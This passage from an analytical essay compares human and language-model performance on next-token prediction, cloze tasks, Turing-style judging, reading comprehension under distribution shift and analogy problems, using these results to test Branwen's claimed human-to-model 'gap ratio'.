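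*Information Theory*, a set of lecture slides (Tune, 2013), gives another figure from this experiment, 1.34 bits. It comes from averaging the twelve bettors' returns, and the richest bettor dominates that average. If the other eleven had lost everything, the result would still be 1.29 + (log2 12)/75, or 1.34. The figure is close to the best bettor's score and well below the typical one.

Mahoney points out that people tend to bet too much on unlikely events, so their bets overstate the entropy of English. This bias is a flaw in an entropy estimate, but it counts as human error in a gap ratio, because a model's loss also includes the error from badly set probabilities.

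### A neural network on the same passage

In the 1990s, Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, asked why people were still so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. Because Cover and King had printed their passage, a language-model researcher could later run an LSTM on the same 75 characters. The network had been trained on Wikipedia. It then processed the preceding text of the biography, which the bettors had also been able to read, and in one version it kept adjusting its weights to the text.

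| Predictor | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Average of the twelve people | 1.59 |
| LSTM without adjustment | 1.44 |
| LSTM with adjustment | 1.31 |
| Best of the twelve people | 1.29 |
| Committee of all twelve | 1.25 |

The adjusted network's gap ratio is 1.02 against the best person and 0.82 against the average person, so the network does slightly worse than the best person but better than the average person.

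The difference between the network and the best person, 0.02 bits per character, is too small to mean much over only 75 characters. It adds up to 1.5 bits, which could come from a single letter to which the network gave about a third of the person's probability. The best person was probably also somewhat lucky, having been picked from twelve people by their scores on the same 75 characters. The comparison does show that an LSTM, a type of network older than the GPT models, was already in the human range on this passage.

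### Why 0.6 or 0.7 bits is not a human score

*The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) summarises Shannon's result as about 1 bit per character. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a lower human figure of 0.7. It cites no experiment for that figure, though it soon quotes a passage that gives Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3.

The figure of 0.6 is the lowest entropy the text could have if an ideal player had produced those guess counts, and no player actually scored it. To reach a loss of 0.6, a person would need a text in which every letter was like those in the second example above, either certain or an even choice between a few candidates. They would also have to recognise each case and set their probabilities to match. Shannon did not ask the player for probabilities. When Cover and King had people express them through bets, the best individual score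 was 1.26.

Branwen uses the 0.7 to argue that models were still more than 0.4 bits behind people. But a model with a loss of 1.1 would already be ahead of every individual bettor. Dividing the LessWrong participant's estimate of 0.62 for GPT-3 on web text by the best Jefferson bettor's 1.29 would give a gap ratio of about 0.5 instead of 2. The texts, alphabets and amount of context all differ, so that ratio is not a measurement either. Still, none of these experiments supports a human loss of 0.7, let alone the 0.31 implied by Branwen's calculation of when models would reach human level.

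### Shannon's game with 683 players

Ren and colleagues repeated the guessing game on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They also tried Cover and King's betting method, but most participants gave up before finishing. In the guessing game, 683 people made 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The share of correct first guesses rose from under 20% at the start of a sentence to nearly 80% at the 100th letter. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.41 bits, at the 70th letter.

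To estimate what the bound would be with unlimited context, they fitted the curve

F(n) = A × n^(β − 1) + h

where n is the position of the letter and h is the value that the curve approaches as n grows. Using all the sessions, h was about 1.4. The figure they report as their result, 1.22, comes from only the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter.

Selecting good sessions makes sense for estimating the entropy of English, since bad guesses only loosen the upper bound, but it makes 1.22 a poor estimate of how well people usually predict. A session was one person guessing one sentence, so choosing the best sessions also selects easy sentences and lucky guesses. Even the full sample probably favours good players at later letters, because each player had only as many guesses as the sentence had characters, and those who guessed badly ran out first. Ren and colleagues also could not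 stop participants from searching online for the answers.

With such a large sample, they could check how reliable the earlier experiments were. When they drew only 100 sessions at a time, the estimates averaged 1.34 instead of 1.41, and 90% of them fell between 1.12 and 1.47. Small samples give low estimates because they miss rare, hard letters. Shannon had 100 guesses at each position, so the difference between his 1.3 and their 1.41 could easily be chance.

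### Eight people and four books

Moradi, Grzymala-Busse and Roberts (1998), in *Entropy of English text*, varied both the text and the person, so their experiment is the most direct evidence here on whether human error changes with the domain. Four men and four women worked through 100 passages from each of four books: a textbook on digital signal processing, the children's book *101 Dalmatians*, the novel *Scruples II*, and a United States government aviation handbook. They saw the first 31 letters of each passage and guessed the 32nd until they got it right. The researchers then calculated Shannon's upper bound for each person on each book.

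The 32 scores ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits per letter. Seven of the eight people scored best on the textbook and second best on the children's book. All four men scored worst on the aviation handbook, but none of the women did.

The effect of the text is clearest among the men. Their losses ranged from 1.65 to 2.27 bits on the textbook and from 2.5 to 3.0 on the handbook, so the worst result on the textbook was better than the best on the handbook. Given these ranges, the four men's average loss must lie between 1.81 and 2.12 bits on the textbook and between 2.63 and 2.88 on the handbook. The handbook therefore added between 0.5 and 1.1 bits to their average loss.

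People's scores also differed on the same book. On the textbook, the eight scores ran from 1.62 to 2.28 bits, and Moradi and colleagues concluded that the result of Shannon's game depends on who plays it. Much of this spread could be chance, because each score comes from only 100 guesses. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, one person guessed every letter of 100 passages from the novel, and the counts for the 32nd letter imply a standard error of about 0.23 bits. With that error, if eight equally good people each guessed 100 separate passages, their scores would typically spread over about 0.65 bits, close to the 0.66 on the textbook. But the eight people in the study all guessed the same passages, which removes part of the noise, so some of the difference between them may be real.

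Cover and King's results are better evidence that people differ. Their twelve bettors bet on the same 75 letters, and the best and worst differed by 0.61 bits per letter, or 46 bits over the passage. A bettor who puts only a thousandth of their capital on the correct letter loses 10 bits, so it would take four or five such mistakes to explain the difference.

Among Moradi's men, the change from the textbook to the handbook therefore affected scores at least about as much as the difference between people. The women's results do not follow the same order. This may be chance, or which text is hardest may depend on what the reader knows. Shannon had found that people scored somewhat worse on scientific writing than on ordinary literary English, but most of Moradi's participants did best on the textbook. Familiarity may explain this, since for an earlier test on the same book, Moradi and colleagues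 had picked someone who knew the terminology. The experiment also used only one book of each kind, so it cannot show whether the results hold for other textbooks or government documents.

The scores are high partly because people saw so little text. Moradi and colleagues limited the context to 31 letters because their earlier experiment, like one that Burton and Licklider published in 1955, showed no gain from longer context. In Ren and colleagues' much larger sample, however, people improved with up to about 100 letters of context. Moradi's participants would probably have done better on every book if they had had a whole page to read.

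In an early comparison with a machine, Moradi and colleagues also trained a rule-learning program called LERS on part of the novel and had it guess the fourth letter from the previous three. It scored 2.46 bits, against 2.62 for a person, so with almost no context it did as well as a person, or slightly better. With 31 letters of context, it could not guess at all because it had too few examples to find any rule that applied.

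Moradi's results mean that the human loss, the denominator of the general gap, changes from one domain to the next. If a model had the same loss on the textbook and the handbook, its gap ratio against the average man would be between 24% and 59% higher on the textbook, because men predicted the textbook better. Dividing a model's loss on one kind of text by a human score from another can therefore produce an error of that size. The results also weaken the case for Branwen's unstated premise. People, like models, do worse on unusual text, so the gap widens there only if the model's loss grows by a larger factor than the human loss.

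These human scores include the entropy floor, and Shannon's game cannot separate that floor from people's excess loss. The handbook may be less predictable for anyone, in which case people's excess loss could be the same on both books.

### The "human" perplexity of 12

The perplexity of 12 in Omohundro's comparison comes from a rating study. Shen and colleagues took 400 newspaper sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark and kept the first eight words of each. They had 24 language models complete the sentences by always adding the most probable next word. They mixed the results with the original sentences and asked 288 people online to judge whether a human or a machine had written each ending, on a scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human".

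A model's score was the number of its sentences judged clearly human divided by the number judged clearly unhuman. The best model, an LSTM with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51, while the original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores against the logarithm of their perplexity and extended it to a score of 7.95, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12.

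The 7.95 measures how human the newspaper's sentences sound, not how well a person predicts them. One opening was "Wednesday was the first day at school for", and the original sentence continued with "quadruplets". The journalist knew what the story was about, but a reader would almost never guess that word. A person predicting the next word could have a perplexity far above 12 and still write sentences that everyone accepts as human.

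Ratings are also only loosely related to perplexity. An LSTM with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, while another with a perplexity of 39.8 scored 2.91. The scores may partly reflect how the models chose words, since always taking the most probable word can produce dull or repetitive text even when the probabilities are good.

The extrapolation extends far beyond the data. On the logarithmic scale, the distance from a perplexity of 33.6 to 12 is nearly half the range covered by the 24 models, and the target score is more than double the best model's. The cubic fits the existing points well, with an adjusted R² of 0.95, but that is little evidence of its shape beyond them. If simpler curves are drawn through the weakest and the best LSTM, a straight line against the logarithm of perplexity reaches the target score of 7.95 at a perplexity of 9, while a power law reaches it at 19.5.

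Shen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound on the performance of a perfect language model. They reason that a perfect model's sentences should sound at least as human as the originals, but that sounding human does not make a model perfect. Raters also judged some of the originals clearly unhuman because they contained technical terms or badly split words, so the true target should be above 7.95. Both points imply that a perfect model's perplexity would be 12 or lower, but neither gives the perplexity of a person.

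As a check, they convert Shannon's lower bound of 0.648 bits per character to a perplexity per word. At 5.5 characters per word, the result is 2^(0.648 × 5.5), or 11.8, which they describe as consistent with their own bound of 12. But Shannon's bound is the lowest perplexity that the text could allow, while theirs is the highest that a perfect model should have. The match also depends on using the lower of Shannon's two bounds, since the same conversion turns his upper bound of 1.3 bits into a perplexity of 142.

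## People and models predicting the same text

In 2020, Branwen and the others had human figures only from letter games, ratings and an unsourced range. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then had people and language models predict the same passages token by token. Shlegeris and colleagues posted the results in 2022 and published a revised version after peer review. The passages came from OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the English web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. OpenWebText covers far more subjects than the Penn Treebank or LAMBADA.

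### Guessing the next token

In the first game, 60 people made 18,530 guesses. Each player started on a random passage, guessed the next token, saw the correct one and moved on to the token after it. The players were either Redwood's staff and advisers or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

The players guessed 29% of tokens correctly, and GPT-3 guessed 56% correctly. GPT-3's error rate was 44% and the players' was 71%, which gives a gap ratio of 0.62. GPT-3's accuracy was 49% in an earlier write-up, which would make the ratio 0.72. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, scored higher than every player. Practice made little difference. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

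GPT-Neo's training data, a collection called the Pile, may include some of the test pages, and memorising them could have raised its score. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore compared its accuracy on passages from the Pile that it had and had not trained on. GPT-Neo-1.3B, a larger version, got 54.5% right on the passages it had trained on and 54.7% on the others, so memorising particular pages probably did not help it much. Shlegeris and colleagues did not run this check on GPT-3.

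A more serious problem is that the players did not know GPT-2's tokens well. If the text continues with "walking" and the player enters "walk", the guess is wrong, even though the player had the right verb. One player reported losing many guesses by leaving out spaces and punctuation. When peer reviewers asked for more analysis, Shlegeris and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the 62% of tokens that were whole words. The gap between people and models became much smaller.

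Tokenization may not explain all of that change. The whole-word filter also removes many rare names, and models may estimate the frequency of such names better than people do. If so, some of the advantage the filter removes is real skill at predicting web text. The 0.62 is therefore probably too favourable to GPT-3 as a comparison of skill, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

### Estimating human perplexity from odds

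The second game was meant to measure human perplexity. It had 54 participants, who made 1,640 comparisons on 120 passages of up to 120 tokens. For each comparison, the player saw a passage and two candidates for the next token. One was the true token, and GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, had generated the other. The player pressed one of 11 buttons, from 1% to 99%, to estimate the probability that the first candidate was the true one.

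Let y be the true token, h(y) the probability that people give it, and g(y) the probability that GPT-2-small gives it. The method estimates the human loss in four steps:

1. Convert each answer into odds. If a player gives the other candidate, x, 20% and the true token 80%, the odds are r(x) = h(x) / h(y) = 0.25.
2. Add the odds over the whole vocabulary. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the total is 1 / h(y). This gives the probability of the true token without asking for it directly.
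3. Estimate the total from a sample, because nobody can answer 50,000 questions about one passage. GPT-2-small draws the candidates, so likely tokens come up most often. Dividing each r(x) by g(x) corrects for this, and the average of the results estimates the total. This technique is importance sampling.
4. Multiply by g(y), take the logarithm and average over passages. The result is the difference between the human loss and GPT-2-small's loss, which is known.

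Written out, the estimate is

human loss − GPT-2-small's loss ≈ (1/N) × Σ log[(1/n) × Σ r(x) × g(y) / g(x)]

where N is the number of passages and n the number of candidates drawn for each.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and people give the true token a probability of 50% and the others 30% and 20%. GPT-2-small gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Dividing each human probability by the true token's gives odds of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2, so h(y) is 1/2. The terms in the inner sum are 1, 1.2 and 2.4. Their average, weighted by how often GPT-2-small draws each token, is 1.2, so the human loss is log 1.2, or 0.18 nats, higher than GPT-2-small's.

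The example also shows why a small sample makes people look better than they are. The third token has the largest term, but it has a 35% chance of not coming up in ten draws. Without it, the average is typically about 1.07 and the estimated difference only 0.06 nats. Shlegeris and colleagues tested the method on models with known losses. With about 40 draws per passage, it underestimated the loss by up to 0.5 bits. The game itself had only about ten draws per passage.

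The players also knew that a model had produced the wrong candidate. Someone who thought that GPT-2-small wrote exactly like a person would answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about h. To prevent this, the scoring rule gave

points = 1000 × g(correct token) × [log p − log 0.5]

where p is the probability that the player gave the correct candidate. Under this rule, players do best in the long run by answering as if they had not known where the wrong candidate came from.

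People had a higher estimated perplexity than the language models. The paper shows the human estimate only in a chart, but describes the difference in loss as much larger than 0.5 bits. A difference of 0.5 bits would correspond to a 41% difference in perplexity. People still did worse when the calculation left out random halves of the players, and when it used only the 84 passages in which the next token was a whole word.

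Cover and King's betting experiment also suggests that human perplexity is high. The average was 1.59 bits per character, which is a perplexity of about 140 per token at OpenWebText's average of 4.5 characters per token. GPT-Neo-125M was tested on different text, but its perplexity was much lower, at 29 on unseen text from the Pile.

### Calibration, buttons and the later correction

A person may predict text well but state probabilities badly, and the second game's results don't separate these two skills. The method assumes that all players have the same probabilities in mind, so it averages their odds. If nine players give a wrong candidate 10% (odds of 1/9) and a tenth gives it 99% (odds of 99), that one overconfident answer raises the average odds from 0.11 to 10.

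The buttons also limit the players, who can't give a wrong token odds lower than 1 to 99. If a player who was certain of the right token answered for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the odds would add up to 1 + 50,256/99, or about 509, and the player's estimated probability for the right token would be only 0.2%. In practice, GPT-2-small rarely generates absurd candidates, so the effect is much smaller. Shlegeris and colleagues also rounded the models' answers to the same 11 values, which makes the comparison fairer. Coarser rounding raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly affected the players', so some of the models' advantage comes from fine distinctions between probabilities.

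Some players found the scoring hard to understand. One got only 2 points for a correct answer at 99% and assumed that the model had also given the token a high probability. The published formula implies that GPT-2-small had given it only about 0.3%. The formula awards almost no points for tokens like this, although surprising tokens contribute most to the loss.

The claims became weaker over time. In the first write-up, people did worse than even a two-layer model that the team had built as a minimal example. When Shlegeris and colleagues posted the paper in 2022, they named GPT3-Ada, with an estimated 350 million parameters, in the abstract as a model that beat people. In the abstract of the published version, they name GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. Fabien Roger, who designed the perplexity game, later wrote that the original results were slightly overstated and that he had changed his mind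 about GPT-2-small. He was still confident that people do far worse than the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

Another objection is that the players were beginners. People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years, but nobody has trained that long at guessing tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues think that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, but probably not much larger models. The seven players who practised for five hours had not begun to catch up.

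### Fifty people and a podcast

An experiment with whole words avoids the tokenization problem. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had fifty people guess each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast, showing them the right word after each guess. On average, people guessed 28% of the words correctly, and GPT-2 guessed 36%. Always guessing "the" would get 6%.

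The 28% is the average accuracy of one person, although Shlegeris and colleagues cite it as the accuracy of an ensemble of fifty. Goldstein and colleagues report that the fifty people's most common guess and GPT-2's top guess were both right for 27.6% of the words. Only the group was right for another 9.2%, and only GPT-2 for another 8.4%. In total, the group was right for 36.8% of the words and GPT-2 for 36.0%. GPT-2's gap ratio is therefore 0.89 against one person and 1.01 against the fifty people combined.

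The conditions favoured GPT-2, which could use up to 1,024 tokens, while people saw only the last ten words on the screen and had to remember the rest of the story. The gap between GPT-2 and one person was still smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and the Redwood players. This could be because GPT-2 is the weaker model, people were guessing whole words, or the podcast required less specialist knowledge than random web pages.

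### Predictions that people make while reading

People might predict text better than they can show in a guessing game. Reading times offer a way to check this without asking readers to report their predictions. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists can test whether a model's probabilities explain where readers slow down.

Early language models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since about 2022, researchers have found the reverse. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain et al., 2024) found that GPT-2-small explained reading times substantially better than GPT-3. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that this happens because current models predict many words that readers cannot, and attributes the difference to two kinds of memory.

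The first is long-term memory. A reader can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" only by remembering the fact. An English-speaking child has typically encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also memorize a text after far fewer exposures than people do. In line with this, an analysis of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than readers did, and that the gap was wider for larger models.

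The second is short-term memory. A current model can use everything in its context window, which may hold tens of thousands or even millions of words. In experiments with texts that repeated a passage, models gave the repeated words probabilities near one, while people predicted them less accurately. When researchers restrict a model's access to earlier words, its predictions generally match human reading times better.

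This evidence avoids the problems with tokens, buttons and practice, but it is less direct. Reading times depend on more than prediction, and they do not provide a human loss for a gap ratio. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary. The experiments with repeated passages are the most direct evidence because they compare people's and models' predictions of the same words.

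The findings about short-term memory also weaken the case for expecting a larger gap on book-length text. That case rested on GPT-3's narrow context window, but models can now take in a whole book, while people forget what happened earlier. This should lower the gap ratio for prediction on long texts.

### Predicting what people would say

Psychologists usually measure human prediction with the cloze task, in which people complete an unfinished sentence. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models, with people's answers to 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 answers. For example, people most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive".

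Larger models matched people's answers better, but even the best of them, Pythia-2.8B, matched poorly. When 75% of people gave a word, it assigned that word a probability of only about 25%. Assigning 75% instead would lower the loss by 1.1 nats each time that word came up.

This is consistent with the Redwood results because the model is predicting something different. The sentence openings have no original ending, so the model has to predict how people complete them when asked. People's answers differ from what writers put on the web. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) cites earlier work in which people's answers were more concrete, more familiar and more closely related to the preceding words than the predictions of a simple model of web text. That tendency would make people worse at predicting web pages, and training on web pages would make a model worse at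 predicting people's answers.

Cloze answers might seem a simple source for the missing human loss, but they are too coarse. The datasets that Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, used have about 40 to 90 answers per word. A word that nobody gave would have a probability of zero and therefore an infinite loss, so they smooth the counts:

probability = (number of people who gave the word + 1) / (number of answers + V)

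V is a constant that the researcher chooses. If all 40 people gave the right word, its probability would be only 17% and its loss 1.77 nats with V at 200, the value Nair and Oh settled on. With V at 50, the probability would be 46% and the loss 0.79 nats. A human perplexity calculated this way would therefore depend heavily on V, though this does not matter much for Nair and Oh's purpose, which was to explain reading times.

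Nair and Oh also show that coarse data can make human predictions look worse than they are. GPT-2's probabilities explained reading times better than cloze answers did on four of six measures. But when they recalculated GPT-2's probabilities from a sample of its guesses as small as the set of human answers, GPT-2 was no longer the better predictor. Coarse data may also have made the Redwood players look worse, since they had only 11 buttons and most passages had only about ten draws.

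### Why breadth favours the model

Branwen, writing about GPT-3, expected the ratio to rise above 2 once the comparison covered all domains. For text prediction, the best available comparison on broad material gives a ratio below 1 for GPT-3, and newer models predict text better than GPT-3 did.

Subtracting the unavoidable error from both error rates would probably bring the ratio further below 1. If a perfect predictor still guessed wrong on 35% of the tokens, for example, GPT-3's excess error would be 9 percentage points and the players' would be 36, a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.62.

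Breadth helps the model partly because no person knows every subject. Suppose there are ten subjects and each person knows one. A person's loss is 3.0 nats per token in their own subject and 4.0 in the others, while the model's is 3.3 in all ten. The gap ratio is 1.10 in the person's own subject. Across all ten, the person averages 3.9, so the ratio falls to 0.85. If each subject's test is taken by a specialist in that subject, the ratio is 1.10 again.

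Branwen's inference therefore also depends on who counts as "a human". Adding subjects tends to lower the ratio if the human is one person tested on everything, but not necessarily if it is a suitable specialist for each subject. The specialist is the better comparison for judging whether a model could replace people in their jobs, because specialists do work such as writing court judgments and chemistry papers.

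Some evidence suggests that subject knowledge affects people's predictions. Moradi's participants scored very differently on different books. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which researchers trained language models on specialist text, such as biology and physics textbooks. A moderate amount of this training made the models better at explaining the reading times of experts in those fields, but too much made them worse. This suggests that models can learn to predict a field's texts better than its experts do, but nobody has directly tested specialists against a model on text from their field.

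The comparisons so far also lack human scores for each kind of text. The Redwood paper pools all its passages, so people might have predicted dialogue better than the models and sports results much worse, and the pooled score wouldn't show it. Goldstein and colleagues used a single podcast. The Provo corpus, one of the datasets in Nair and Oh's study, has about 40 human guesses for each word in 55 short passages from news articles, science magazines and fiction. Researchers could use it to compare human and model accuracy on these three kinds of text, although the results would be rough with so few passages.

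OpenWebText also contains only English web pages, the material on which these models should do best. The ratio of 0.62 is weak evidence about private letters, or about languages with little writing online. Branwen's missing premise could still be true of those. But those kinds of text would need very high ratios, or a lot of weight in the average, to bring it above two.

### Barnett's objection and Shah's reply

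Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objected that next-token prediction is the wrong measure of human-level language ability. He argued that people build language models to write text, so the comparison should be about writing. He gave the example of a robot that learns tennis by imitating human players. Most people would say it had reached human level when it played as well as a person, not when it could predict a player's next muscle movement.

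Barnett also made a more formal argument. A language model defines probabilities for whole texts, and the "true" distribution of internet articles is set by what people write. An article by a person is likely to have a fairly high probability under that distribution. A long article by a model of the time would probably lose coherence in a way that no person's would, so its probability would be extremely low. He concluded that people were still better at the whole-text task, even though they were worse at predicting tokens. He proposed a test in which judges try to tell generated articles from real ones.

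Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the log-probability of a long text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a predictor that does better token by token does better on long texts. Writing a novel is a different task from predicting one, just as composing music is different from playing it. He also objected to Barnett's standard because, if the true distribution is whatever people write, people are perfect at the task by definition and no AI system can ever beat them. Shah doubted that he could pass the test himself, because if he had to imitate internet text in general, a judge who learned from experience would begin to recognise his style.

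Barnett accepted that a person would probably have a very high loss on internet text as a whole, because it includes kinds of text the person would never think of. He answered that one could restrict the comparison to texts people care about, such as books.

Both arguments can be right, because rare mistakes affect prediction and writing very differently. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that it assigns 0.1% of its probability at every token to something no person would write. Its loss on real text rises by only 0.001 nats per token, which is too little to notice. But if it writes 1,000 tokens, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be such a mistake. A person, by contrast, may write a whole article without an inhuman sentence yet be bad at guessing how other people's articles continue.

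Shah's argument is therefore correct about the loss, which is the measure in Branwen's original claim. But Branwen used the claim to estimate when a model could replace human writers, and Barnett's argument matters more for that purpose. A ratio below 1 on web text is only weak evidence that a model could replace them, because GPT-2 comes close to people or beats them at prediction but writes less coherently.

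### Tests with human judges

There is a mathematical link between a model's loss and how long its writing can fool a judge. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains it in an essay on a forecasting method by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write each token. The judge reads one token at a time and keeps a running estimate of the odds. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds by about the model's excess loss. A judge who decides when the odds reach 10 to 1 therefore needs about

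tokens needed = ln 10 / (model's loss − entropy floor)

Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text the judge needs. For GPT-3, the two fitted curves described earlier give an excess loss of 0.19 or 0.28 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about 8 to 12 tokens.

Liu estimates that human judges need 5 to 14 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell a model from a person. The estimate is based on "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the other party was human. They were right in 60–70% of cases. The estimate is rough because the game used several models with unpublished losses, so Liu had to assume an excess loss for them.

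The formula also explains why a model can beat people at prediction long before it writes like them. People predict text imperfectly, so their loss is well above the entropy floor, and a model only needs a lower loss than theirs to beat them. Its loss has to come very close to the floor before its writing can fool a patient judge. "Human level" therefore refers to two points on the loss curve, and small models had reached the first, the human loss, by 2022.

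In short conversations, models have since reached the second in practice. Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Even a perfect imitation would fool an ideal judge only half the time, so the 73% also reflects judges' mistaken ideas about how people write. A five-minute chat is also much shorter than the articles Barnett had in mind, which gives a model far fewer chances to contradict itself.

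## Retesting people and models on changed material

A more direct test of Branwen's unstated premise is to keep the task the same, change the material, and measure both people and models again. If he was right, the gap ratio should be higher on the new material than on the benchmark. A model can lose more points than people do without raising the ratio. If its error goes from 20% to 30% while people's goes from 5% to 10%, it loses twice as many points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 3.

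### Reading questions from four sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, ran this test on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD item has a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a phrase in the paragraph. The score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

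P is the share of words in the given answer that also appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the given one. If the reference is "11 kids" and someone answers "11", P is 1, R is 1/2 and F1 is 67%.

Miller and colleagues built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each, from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They followed SQuAD's original procedure closely, giving the online workers who wrote the questions the same instructions and matching the lengths of the passages. They ran more than 100 models that developers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. The human scores came from the researchers themselves, who each practised on 500 questions with feedback and together answered about 1,000 from each set.

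On average, the models scored 3.8 points lower on the *New York Times* than on the original test, 14.0 lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on Amazon. People scored 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points lower, respectively. The table shows how these drops change the gap ratio of BERT-Large, a Google model that was among the ten best on the leaderboard. Error is 100 minus F1.

| Test set | Human error | BERT-Large's error | Difference | Gap ratio |
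|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 4.9 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| New Wikipedia | 7.6 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| *New York Times* | 5.0 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Reddit | 7.8 | 18.8 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 2.4 |

The new Wikipedia set is the best baseline for the other three, because the same procedure produced all four. The ratio of BERT-Large's error to human error doubles from Wikipedia to Amazon. The human scores come from samples of about 1,000 questions, so the human error on Amazon could be off by up to 1.7 points either way. The Amazon ratio is therefore between 2.0 and 3.1, well above the range of 1.0 to 1.5 for the new Wikipedia set.

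XLNet, the model at the top of the leaderboard, had the same score as people on the original test, 95.1. The ratio of its error to human error was 1.0 on both Wikipedia sets and 2.3 on Amazon. A much weaker model, AllenNLP BiDAF, lost about twice as many points as XLNet between Wikipedia and Amazon, but its ratio rose by a smaller factor, from 3.1 to 5.5. A large drop can also be specific to one model. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times*, for a ratio of about 3, while other versions of XLNet lost much less.

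These results support Branwen's premise for the leaderboard models of 2020. Someone who looked only at the original benchmark would have concluded that XLNet read as well as a person. But developers had trained these models on SQuAD's own questions about Wikipedia, so the benchmark was unusually close to their training material. GPT-3 wasn't trained this way on the tests in Branwen's comparison, and it learned from a much wider range of text.

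Training on more question sets helped some models. Miller and colleagues also tested systems trained on SQuAD and five other question sets. The best of these, Delphi, beat every leaderboard model on the Reddit and Amazon test sets. Many of the others were hardly more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone, and all of them remained well below people.

### Analogies in an invented alphabet

Later experiments used analogies to test models with broader training. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the string a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In their *Response* (2023), Hodel and West disputed the conclusion that GPT-3 had a general ability to reason about new problems. They gave GPT-3 similar problems in a shuffled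 alphabet, and it did much worse than people.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and three GPT models on a larger set of variations. For the letter-string problems, they used alphabets with 2 to 20 letters rearranged, and alphabets made of symbols such as punctuation marks. Each problem included its alphabet, so nobody had to memorise it.

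On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell on changed alphabets, most of all with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 45%, a gap ratio of 2.2. When problems had one added complication, such as a longer string or one in reverse order, people solved 36% and GPT-4 solved 27%, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio cannot exceed 1.6 when people get 64% wrong, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 coped better with harder problems.

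Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrix, a test that Webb and colleagues had invented. The solver sees a grid of digits that follows a rule across its rows and columns, and fills in the one blank cell. In the original test, the blank is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Version of the digit matrices | Human error | GPT-4's error | Gap ratio |
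|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.5% | 19.0% | 0.67 |
| Symbols for digits | 29.6% | 20.8% | 0.70 |
| Blank in a random position | 22.9% | 52.3% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 did better than people on the original test and with unfamiliar symbols, but made more than twice as many errors as people when the blank moved to a different cell. It could locate the blank in any of the nine cells of a sample grid, so it had understood the format. One possible explanation for the errors, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test, is that when the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what developers train GPT models to predict.

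In Lewis and Mitchell's third test, GPT-4 and people chose which of two stories was the better analogy for each of 18 short stories. GPT-4 was right every time when the correct story came first, but only 13 of 18 times when it came second. People scored 78% either way. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct story to remove superficial similarities, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. The gap ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.92, but with so few stories this could be chance.

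### The dispute about counting

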